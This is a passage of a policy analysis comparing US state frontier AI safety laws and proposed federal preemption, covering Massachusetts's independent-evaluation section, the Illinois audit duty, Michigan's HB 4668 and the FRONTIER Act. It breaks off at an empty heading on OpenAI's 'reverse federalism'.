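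Suppose the startup promises to give each new model a written exam on chemical weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. A new model scores 45%, so the startup releases it. The auditor confirms that the exam took place, that the score was below the limit and that the right people signed the form. But the exam tested only what the model could recall. An outside chemist gives the same model a web browser and experiment-planning software and finds that it can guide a beginner past the steps where amateurs usually fail, so the model is dangerous even though the startup kept its promises.

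Ryan reported that Donnie Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The inspection comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because a car inspector checks the car itself against state standards, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan.

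However, Section 164 does not prescribe any particular test, so an evaluator could read the company's documents, ask a few questions and barely use the model. The public report must describe the evaluator's methods, so readers could spot a superficial evaluation, and the attorney general may rate evaluators on the rigor of their work.

### What follows from a bad result

The company must post a link to the evaluator's report on its website, with redactions only for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons. It does not have to withdraw the model, fix it or respond to the report, even if the evaluator concludes that the model could help someone release a nerve agent. Ryan noted that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

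The report could still cause the company trouble. Customers, journalists and other states' regulators would read it. If the company kept claiming that the model was safe, the attorney general could seek a fine for a misleading statement, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A person harmed by the model could also cite the report to show that the company knew of the danger.

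The Massachusetts bill's penalty clause does not mention failing to hire an evaluator, though it covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The yearly audit would not catch this failure because it excludes the evaluation duty. The attorney general would notice that no evaluator had certified its independence, and could argue that the missing link to a report counts as a missing document. But a company could reply that it cannot publish a link to a report that does not exist. Illinois's fines expressly cover missing audits. The Massachusetts attorney general could narrow the gap through regulations, but adding a sentence to the bill would work better.

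### The objections and the replies

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois act, but they disagree about Massachusetts. Anthropic called the proposal the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and Finegold on 18 and 19 August, asking the state to copy the Illinois act instead, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), an account of The Information's reporting in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Google also opposes the proposal, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

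One of OpenAI's two main objections is that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. Defenders benefit from getting strong models early, so a delay would harm them. But Section 164 doesn't require a company to finish an evaluation before a release. Any delay would come from the company's own choices, for example if it preferred to wait for a favorable report, or if the staff preparing the release also had to answer the evaluators' questions. This could happen at a small laboratory, but the argument is weak for a company with OpenAI's resources.

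The other objection is that states should adopt one standard. Inconsistency, Fowler said, "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." This objection hardly applies to the audit, since one auditor could satisfy Illinois and Massachusetts with nearly the same report. The evaluation would be extra work, but it would not conflict with other states' laws. The objection would be stronger if several states demanded their own evaluations on different schedules.

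In testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts, the Cato Institute argued that criteria for evaluating AI go out of date almost as soon as experts introduce them, so the state's measurements would almost certainly be inconsistent with those of other states. Section 164 avoids part of this problem by letting evaluators choose their methods and change them as models improve. But two evaluators may then use different methods, which makes it hard to compare companies' results.

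It is also unclear who would do the work. When industry groups complained that Illinois had no qualified auditors, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the argument weak, pointing first to the date the law takes effect. That reply is less convincing in Massachusetts. Illinois gave auditors until 2028, while the Massachusetts evaluations would begin in 2027, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes rarer skills than checking records. The attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to publish standards for evaluators, so the first evaluators would probably start work without them. Other governments want to use the same small pool of experts. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers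 are still learning about the pitfalls.

Under Section 164, the state would at least help to address the shortage of evaluators. The attorney general would explore licensing evaluators, provide money for new organizations and, if the legislature approved the funds, pay for some evaluations. Public or pooled funding would also reduce the awkwardness of companies paying their own examiners.

Finegold defended the proposal at an Anthropic-sponsored event in Boston in September. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, reported that Finegold thinks states should not have to pursue AI legislation but will continue until there is a federal law. The senator also said the state could have both a strong AI economy and adequate guardrails. Healey and other leaders are trying to attract AI companies and keep startup founders from leaving, but few startups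 would earn enough for the heavier duties to apply.

At the same event, Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America, said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". He said an independent evaluator should verify a company's claim that its technology is safe, and the government should have the power to act. Section 164 provides for an independent evaluator but does not give the government that power.

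### The conference committee

The Senate replaced the text of the House bill with its own, and the House rejected the new text. Each chamber then appointed three members to a conference committee on 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The senators are Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant, and the representatives are Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter. Rodrigues and Michlewitz chair their chambers' budget committees. Durant and Soter are Republicans.

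Formal sessions used to end on 31 July in the second year of a Massachusetts legislature, which would have left little time for a deal. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let legislators meet formally after that date to vote on conference bills. The deadline is now the end of the legislative term on 5 January 2027. A bill that has not reached Governor Healey by then expires, and its sponsors must start again.

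The talks are running late. On 17 November, *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not believe the legislature would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. Neither chamber held a roll call in the week of 23 November (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). On 3 December the economic development bill was still stuck. Mendelsohn reported that Michlewitz said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Rodrigues was optimistic.

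AI may have little to do with the delay. S 3228 is 337 pages long, and Section 164 takes up about 22 of them. The Senate also used the bill to change a tax rebate law that voters had approved, set speed limits for electric bicycles and allow automated speed cameras. A comparison of the governor's, House and Senate versions by the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026) also includes a National Guard museum in Salem. A dispute over any of the large items could block the whole bill, including the AI rules.

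The bill is more likely to pass than Section 164 is to stay in it. Both chambers want the spending, and the House passed its version almost unanimously. But House negotiators have no AI text of their own to defend, two large companies want the evaluation removed, and Illinois has a weaker version they could copy. CSIS found that through June 2026, the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. In Section 164's favor, Finegold is taking part in the negotiations, and Anthropic's support makes it harder to argue that no developer could accept the rules. The negotiators could keep the audit and drop the evaluation, which would give OpenAI roughly what it asked for.

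### Michigan's HB 4668

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on 24 June 2025. It would require "large developers" to write and follow safety protocols against critical risks and to protect certain employees, and it would impose civil sanctions for violations.

Michigan's test for a large developer depends on what a company spends on computing power, not on its revenue or the size of any one model. According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a company must both have developed at least one foundation model whose computing power cost $5 million or more and have foundation models that together cost at least $100 million over 12 months. The Gander, a Michigan news site, describes meeting either figure as enough, which would cover far more companies.

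Suppose a company trains three models in one year, each with 6 × 10^25 operations and $40 million of computing power. The company would be a large developer under Michigan's bill, because each model passes the $5 million threshold and together they cost $120 million. In California it would have no duties, whatever its revenue, because none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. Conversely, a company that trains a single model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million is a frontier developer in California, but Michigan's bill would not cover it.

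California's test is better at identifying the most capable models, because one very large model is usually more dangerous than three medium-sized ones. But Michigan's test covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much, like the startup that New York's final text gave only light duties.

The Michigan bill also defines harm differently from California. A critical risk means death or serious harm to more than 100 people, or more than $100 million in damage, according to *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025). A cyberattack that cost businesses $300 million would count under the Michigan bill but not in California, where the threshold is $1 billion.

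That article connects HB 4668 to New York's RAISE Act, and the bill resembles the act's original March 2025 draft. Both have a $100 million test for computing costs, a threshold of about 100 victims, protection for employees and a third-party audit. New York legislators had dropped the employee protection and the audit by the time they passed their bill, twelve days before Lightner introduced HB 4668. California's SB 53 was still changing in the legislature then, which explains why HB 4668 doesn't look like it. A sponsor in June 2025 who wanted a frontier bill with audits had few other texts to copy. But Michigan's damage threshold is a tenth of New York's, so someone changed the draft before using it.

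HB 4668 has no criminal penalties, but Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, would create felonies and mandatory prison sentences for using, developing or distributing AI systems for criminal purposes. *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favors free markets, criticized both bills together and predicted that they would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. The prediction is hard to believe for HB 4668, because very few companies spend $100 million a year on training models, and none of the leading AI laboratories has its headquarters in Michigan.

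The bill went first to the House Judiciary Committee, although the Mackinac Center listed it in the Communications and Technology Committee. At least one witness spoke at a committee hearing. The Gander reported that Kroth, a Michigan native, was proud to see the state engaging with AI. According to LegiPlex, a committee approved the bill on 11 September 2025, and the House referred it again a week later. LegiList's *HB 4668* still showed it in a House committee in March 2026.

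HB 4668 lapses when the two-year session ends, and the legislature will probably adjourn for the last time this session in late December. Before then, the bill would need to pass both chambers and be signed by the governor. The Senate, which has a Democratic majority, has not yet considered it.

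## What would the bills in Congress do to state frontier laws?

Congress has not passed a law overriding any state frontier AI law, and the main bill that would do so, the FRONTIER Act, expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors intend it to replace the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the text never defines "new", so a court could conclude that those laws survive. In November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the bill's leading Democrat proposed letting states keep stricter rules. President Trump would have to sign such a law, and the White House has asked Congress for nearly the opposite.

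### The moratorium and the White House plan

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Supporters tried shortening it to five years, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

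The moratorium offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. If it had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, which it enacted three months after the vote. The vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption in general, because even senators who wanted a national standard had reason to reject a bill without one.

On 20 March 2026, in recommendations that Trump's executive order had requested, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure, control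 over how their own police and schools use AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

Under that division, a state could punish a company whose chatbot defrauded customers, but it could not make the company publish how it tests a model for bioweapons risk before release, which is the core requirement of every state frontier law. The recommendations are not binding, but they are the best available guide to what Trump would sign.

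Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, drafted a much broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The text from the Office of Senator Blackburn has seventeen titles, on subjects including copyright, training data and federal agencies' use of AI. Preemption is near the end, in Section 1701. A bill this broad can attract supporters who care about only one part of it, but each part also brings its own opponents.

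### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before formally introducing a bill.

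The 269-page draft, which Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) summarized, would have made many of the states' requirements federal law. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire federally licensed auditors called independent verification organizations. These auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system with $100 million a year, compared with about $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

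In return, the draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model meets the safety thresholds for release. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI, their general laws, and the common law that lets injured people sue.

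Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, meaning that the duties would become federal and the states would help enforce them. The office also expected the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The sponsors' account is a better authority than the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws.

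Bullock expected courts to strike down more state laws than that. No federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. In cases on similar clauses, judges have looked at the effect of a state law as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on the sale of certain pork in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which states could not do.

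By the same logic, a state rule about what a chatbot may say to a child could count as a rule on development if a company can obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft might preempt child-safety laws such as Idaho's, and would almost certainly preempt a Texas ban on building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Child-safety groups came to oppose the bill for this reason, although it was written to address catastrophic risk.

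### The FRONTIER Act

In late July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced H.R. 9925, a shorter bill that omits the draft's provisions on schools, jobs and research. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The bill would create three tiers of developers:

- Every company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
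- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether its precautions were adequate.

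The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. No state official has that power under the frontier laws passed so far.

The spending test would cover different companies than the states' $500 million revenue test. A startup with $200 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending would need a yearly audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A startup with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in spending would need one only in Illinois.

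The preemption clause in Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. It covers fewer subjects than the June draft's clause but has no end date, whereas the draft's clause would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

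States would keep considerable room to legislate outside the three areas. The bill expressly exempts rules that protect minors, so a state could still enact the chatbot half of a combined bill. Whistleblower protections are not on the list, so Connecticut's SB 5 would probably survive, along with the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws.

A state could apparently also ban the release of an unreasonably risky model, as New York legislators tried to do in 2025, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. It would be odd for Congress to stop states from requiring safety documents while letting them ban the model itself. A court might find that a state ban conflicts with the federal suspension power, but the sponsors would do better to address the question in the text.

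### The Illinois audit and a Massachusetts test

Suppose Massachusetts enacts Section 164 in January 2027, including its duty to let outside experts test the most capable models, and Congress passes one of these texts on 1 March 2027. Illinois's audit duty would already be law, although it does not begin until 2028.

Under the June draft, Illinois could not enforce its audit duty until 1 March 2030. The duty would presumably revive then, because the draft would suspend state laws without repealing them. Massachusetts would have a better argument for keeping its testing duty, which partly concerns models that the public already uses. But evaluators must also have access to unreleased models, and a court that looked at the law's practical effect could treat the whole duty as regulation of development. The court might instead let Massachusetts require tests of released models only.

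**The FRONTIER Act.** Here the result depends on the word "new", which has at least three possible meanings.

It could mean "later than this act". Illinois would then keep its audit, and Massachusetts would keep its testing duty by a margin of two months. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, Massachusetts would have lost the duty. A change in wording from the June draft supports this reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that draft barred states from "continuing in effect" their existing laws, and the FRONTIER Act omits those words.

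Even so, a developer could argue that an audit duty that first binds it in 2028 is new, no matter when the governor signed the law. Massachusetts could face the same argument, because one clause of Section 164 delays the whole chapter until July 2027. States would also have trouble updating their laws. New York's new office can make rules, for example, but any rule that added a disclosure duty would come after the federal act.

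"New" could instead mean "additional to the federal duties". The Illinois audit closely matches the federal one, so it would add little for a company that both laws cover. For the startup with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in spending, the Illinois duty would be additional, so it would be preempted and neither law would require an audit. The Massachusetts testing duty would mostly be preempted, because it applies every 120 days and covers companies too small to need a federal verification organization.

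Finally, "new" could mean "created by the state", as opposed to already required by general law. The clause would then preempt both state duties. The sponsors' explanation supports this reading, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But "new" would then add almost nothing, because nearly every law that imposes a duty creates one. Many judges also give a sponsor's explanation much less weight than the text.

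The text therefore somewhat favors the state laws, but the sponsors' stated purpose weighs against those laws. Until a court decided, a developer that ignored Illinois law would risk violating a law that still applied. The sponsors could end the uncertainty by naming the laws they want to displace or by giving a date.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed making the bill's preemption a floor, which would override only state rules weaker than the federal ones. Illinois could keep its audit and Massachusetts its testing duty, since both are at least as strict as the federal bill for the companies they cover. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline. Whether a state law survived would no longer depend on its date or on the meaning of "new".

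| Text passed on 1 March 2027 | Illinois audit duty | Massachusetts testing duty enacted in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Suspended until March 2030 | Probably suspended, at least for unreleased models |
| FRONTIER Act, "new" means later | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, "new" means additional | Survives only where it matches the federal audit | Mostly falls |
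| FRONTIER Act, "new" means created by a state | Falls | Falls |
| Floor preemption | Survives | Survives |

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", and that a framework written by both parties could outlast a change of president. Supporters also expect a single standard to cost companies less. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports their argument that consistent rules reduce fragmentation and help innovation, and CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal framework with these benefits.

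Preempting the state laws would save developers little while those laws stay so alike, but it would save them more if other states copied Massachusetts. If five states each required a separate evaluation every 120 days, a developer would need about fifteen a year, unless the states agreed to accept each other's evaluations.

Bullock argues for federal rules on different grounds, saying Washington can enforce requirements that states can pass but not enforce. Bullock cites xAI's framework as a vague document that still complies with SB 53, and expects auditors in Illinois to compete to be the least demanding. Federal officials could set minimum standards for frameworks, license auditors and revoke the licenses of careless ones.

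A federal statute could also make the government's behavior more predictable. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock considers this a licensing system improvised under laws written for other purposes, and wants Congress to replace it with one that has proper procedures.

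States would still have a role under the FRONTIER Act. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. That is potentially far more than Illinois can seek under its own act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

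### The case against

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because of the state laws it would prevent. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and Bullock expected them to adopt stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. A three-year suspension would have covered those years. Congress might then have left its 2026 framework in place long after more capable models had made it inadequate.

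Other critics thought the draft offered too little in exchange. The House Democrats' commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the draft, and an advertising campaign targeted Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

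The FRONTIER Act addressed part of this criticism. Bullock had written that most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly displaced state laws only on subjects where it set federal rules. The three areas in Section 9 come close to that. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, and Public Knowledge also endorsed it.

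Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the preemption and the lack of whistleblower protection in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. The bill is weaker on whistleblowers than the draft, which at least protected employees who reported violations of federal law.

A more immediate problem is that the state laws could stop applying before the federal system was ready. The preemption clause would apply from the day the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and a court read "new" broadly, developers could immediately stop reporting to California, New York and Illinois, and might have no federal office to report to until 28 August. They would still have to alert the police to an imminent danger.

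The largest developers' assessments would take longer to begin, becoming compulsory one year after the department licensed the first verification organization with room for a client. If that happened in December 2027, the duty would begin in December 2028, nearly a year after Illinois's audits were due to start. Congress could close both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began. Companies would have to follow their existing rules for only a few more months.

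The federal system would also depend on an office that the bill barely establishes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules, receive the reports and license the verification organizations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill also omits the $100 million a year that was in the June draft. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

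The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies have duties, and the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. If the Under Secretary raised them too far, states could not fill the gap with disclosure, audit or reporting rules of their own. A court could also strike down the federal disclosure duties on free speech grounds, and the bill would not then restore the states' power to impose theirs.

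Many of these objections are weaker under floor preemption, because state laws would stay in effect while the federal office was getting established. But a floor would provide little of the uniformity that led Obernolte and the industry to negotiate.

### What the election changes

Democrats will control both the House and Senate from January 2027. H.R. 9925 will expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to introduce a new bill. Republicans have until then to pass preemption while they control both chambers, most plausibly by attaching it to a bill that Congress has to pass.

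The election also changed the bargaining between the sponsors. In June, Obernolte's party controlled the House, and Trahan accepted broad preemption in return for federal safety rules. From January, Trahan's party will decide which AI bills come to a vote. The proposal for a floor, made sixteen days after the election, would probably suit many Democrats who disliked the original bargain. Some leading House Democrats on AI had opposed the June draft, which was one reason many observers expected it to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

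Trump remains president, however, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that it would still need the president's signature. The White House opposes state regulation of AI development, which a floor would allow. Axios reported in June that the White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

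Trump may also refuse because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's suspension procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. His administration had just forced Anthropic to withdraw a model by other means and may not want that limit.

A compromise is possible if both sides want a federal law more than they want their own version of preemption. Otherwise, most likely, Democrats will not pass a law that bars stricter state rules, Trump will not sign one that allows them, and state laws will stay in force. Massachusetts negotiators therefore have little reason to expect Congress to settle the matter before their own deadline.

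## Do the state laws add up to a common standard, and does another copy help?

California, New York and Illinois have come close to a common standard for frontier developers. They define the covered companies and the risks in almost the same words, and one compliance program can satisfy all three laws. But no state with a Republican legislature has enacted a frontier law. A fourth near-copy would cover almost no company that the first three miss, so it would mainly add another attorney general to enforce similar rules. A state would achieve much more by adding a duty the others lack.

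### Do the definitions match?

The three enacted laws use the same computing power threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk, and have similar geographic reach. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), reads each law as covering any developer whose models people can use in the state, which means every major developer in the world.

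CSIS concluded that governments agree on how to govern frontier AI but disagree on what to govern. It compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. The documents differed on who has duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm qualifies as a catastrophe.

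Most of that disagreement comes from documents other than the three enacted laws, in California, New York and Illinois, which hardly differ on scope. The vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Michigan's bill uses a company's spending as a criterion. The European rules set their main threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, and the code adds risks such as large-scale manipulation of the public.

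Even when states use the same definition, it can be unclear which companies meet it. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that in practice the laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The list is probably too short, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used and Epoch has to estimate it from outside. States depend on developers to count their own operations honestly, and having more states adopt the same threshold would not change that.

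### Do the duties match?

CSIS found four measures in all nine documents: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. The three enacted laws also require reports of critical safety incidents. These laws differ in the following ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
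| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
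| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Register of developers, with a fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to follow another's. A developer that writes its framework at New York's level of detail, reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor meets the strictest version of each shared duty. Crowell & Moring therefore advises companies to build one program for all three states. OpenAI had already designed a Frontier Governance Framework to fit the three states' requirements and released it on 27 May 2026, the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

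The differences in the table are small but easy to get wrong. CSIS wrongly gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, and Crowell & Moring wrongly credits New York with whistleblower protections. If specialist summaries contain these mistakes, a company's own staff could make them too.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington, endorsed the shared core in October. John Bailey's AEI report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good reason for other states to prefer disclosure over technical standards, but a weaker reason to copy the 10^26 threshold, which is itself a prescriptive rule and may become outdated.

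### Do later laws add to earlier ones?

The state laws have converged modestly on a common standard. In July 2025, before any of the three laws existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills then pending in California, New York and Michigan and concluded from their differences that the debate over AI governance was not settled. At that time, New York's bill would have barred some risky releases. Within six months, Governor Hochul had negotiated a text close to California's.

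CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which, after California enacted a version of SB 53 that the industry could accept, other states' bills moved toward it and dropped their most contested provisions. CSIS also found that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones became law. No later state bill in its comparison revived SB 1047's most controversial requirement, the ability to shut a model down completely.

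That describes what happens to a bill inside one legislature, but the enacted laws have added requirements from state to state. New York added a shorter deadline, a register and an office that can make rules, although it left out whistleblower protections. Illinois combined most of the California and New York laws and added the audit that New York legislators had dropped a year earlier. Massachusetts negotiators are considering adding outside evaluations.

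Illinois also complicates the finding that modest bills pass. SB 3312, the state's near-copy of SB 53, failed, while SB 315, which requires an audit, passed the House 110 to 0. A supporter of the CSIS view could reply that the audit was modest by then, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. If so, acceptance by the largest developers predicts a bill's success better than the strictness of its text does, and only in states where Democrats govern. Tennessee's bill, which would have required less of companies than the Illinois act does, died in a Senate committee.

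The agreement among the three state laws is weaker evidence that their approach is sensible than it would be if the legislatures had worked separately. CSIS describes lawmakers who coordinated their bills, with the same companies and many of the same advocacy groups commenting on each one. The European code and the California law even share an adviser, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the report behind SB 53 and is vice chair of a working group on the European code. The agreement is therefore better explained by who took part than by any evidence that disclosure prevents catastrophes.

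### Do the laws cross party lines?

Frontier AI safety bills have drawn support from both parties, but only states that Democrats control entirely have enacted them. Republican leaders in Illinois co-sponsored SB 315, and only one New York senator voted against the final RAISE text. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment pointed to a Republican sponsor in Michigan. The Republican-led bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska all failed.

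Commentators on the right disagree about what the laws represent. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, reviewed the state AI laws of 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could be a template for a federal framework. But the review covered all kinds of AI laws, of which frontier laws are a tiny share, so the agreement it found between red and blue states on subjects like deepfakes or chatbots doesn't show that they agree about catastrophic risk.

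### The privacy laws as a yardstick

Built In, a technology news site, treats California's 2018 consumer privacy act as a precedent for state AI laws. That act gave people the right to see and delete the data that companies hold on them. Nearly three years passed before other states began to follow, but they then did so quickly.

| Year | States that enacted a comprehensive privacy law | Running total |
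|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2019 | None | 1 |
| 2020 | None | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 12 |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | None | 19 |

(Some counts reach 20 because they include Florida's 2023 law, most of which applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.)

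Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law nine months after California, whereas the third state privacy law came three years after the first. But privacy laws crossed party lines with the fourth state, Utah. Of the 19 states with privacy laws, nine have legislatures with Republican majorities, counting Nebraska's officially nonpartisan one.

Most states that later passed privacy laws copied Virginia's rather than California's. Virginia's was easier for companies to comply with, and it gave legislators in conservative states a model that did not come from California. Frontier AI bills have no such alternative yet. If a Republican state enacted a lighter law, other states might copy it more widely than they have copied SB 53.

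Copying a privacy law achieved more than copying SB 53 would. Montana's privacy law gave people there new legal rights over their data against thousands of companies. A Montana copy of SB 53 would require a handful of developers to publish documents that anyone in Montana can already read.

The privacy laws also had not pushed Congress to pass a comprehensive federal law by the end of 2025, seven years after California's statute. The closest attempt, a 2022 bill, passed a House committee 53 to 2 but stalled largely over preemption. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians objected that it would weaken their state's protections.

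### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

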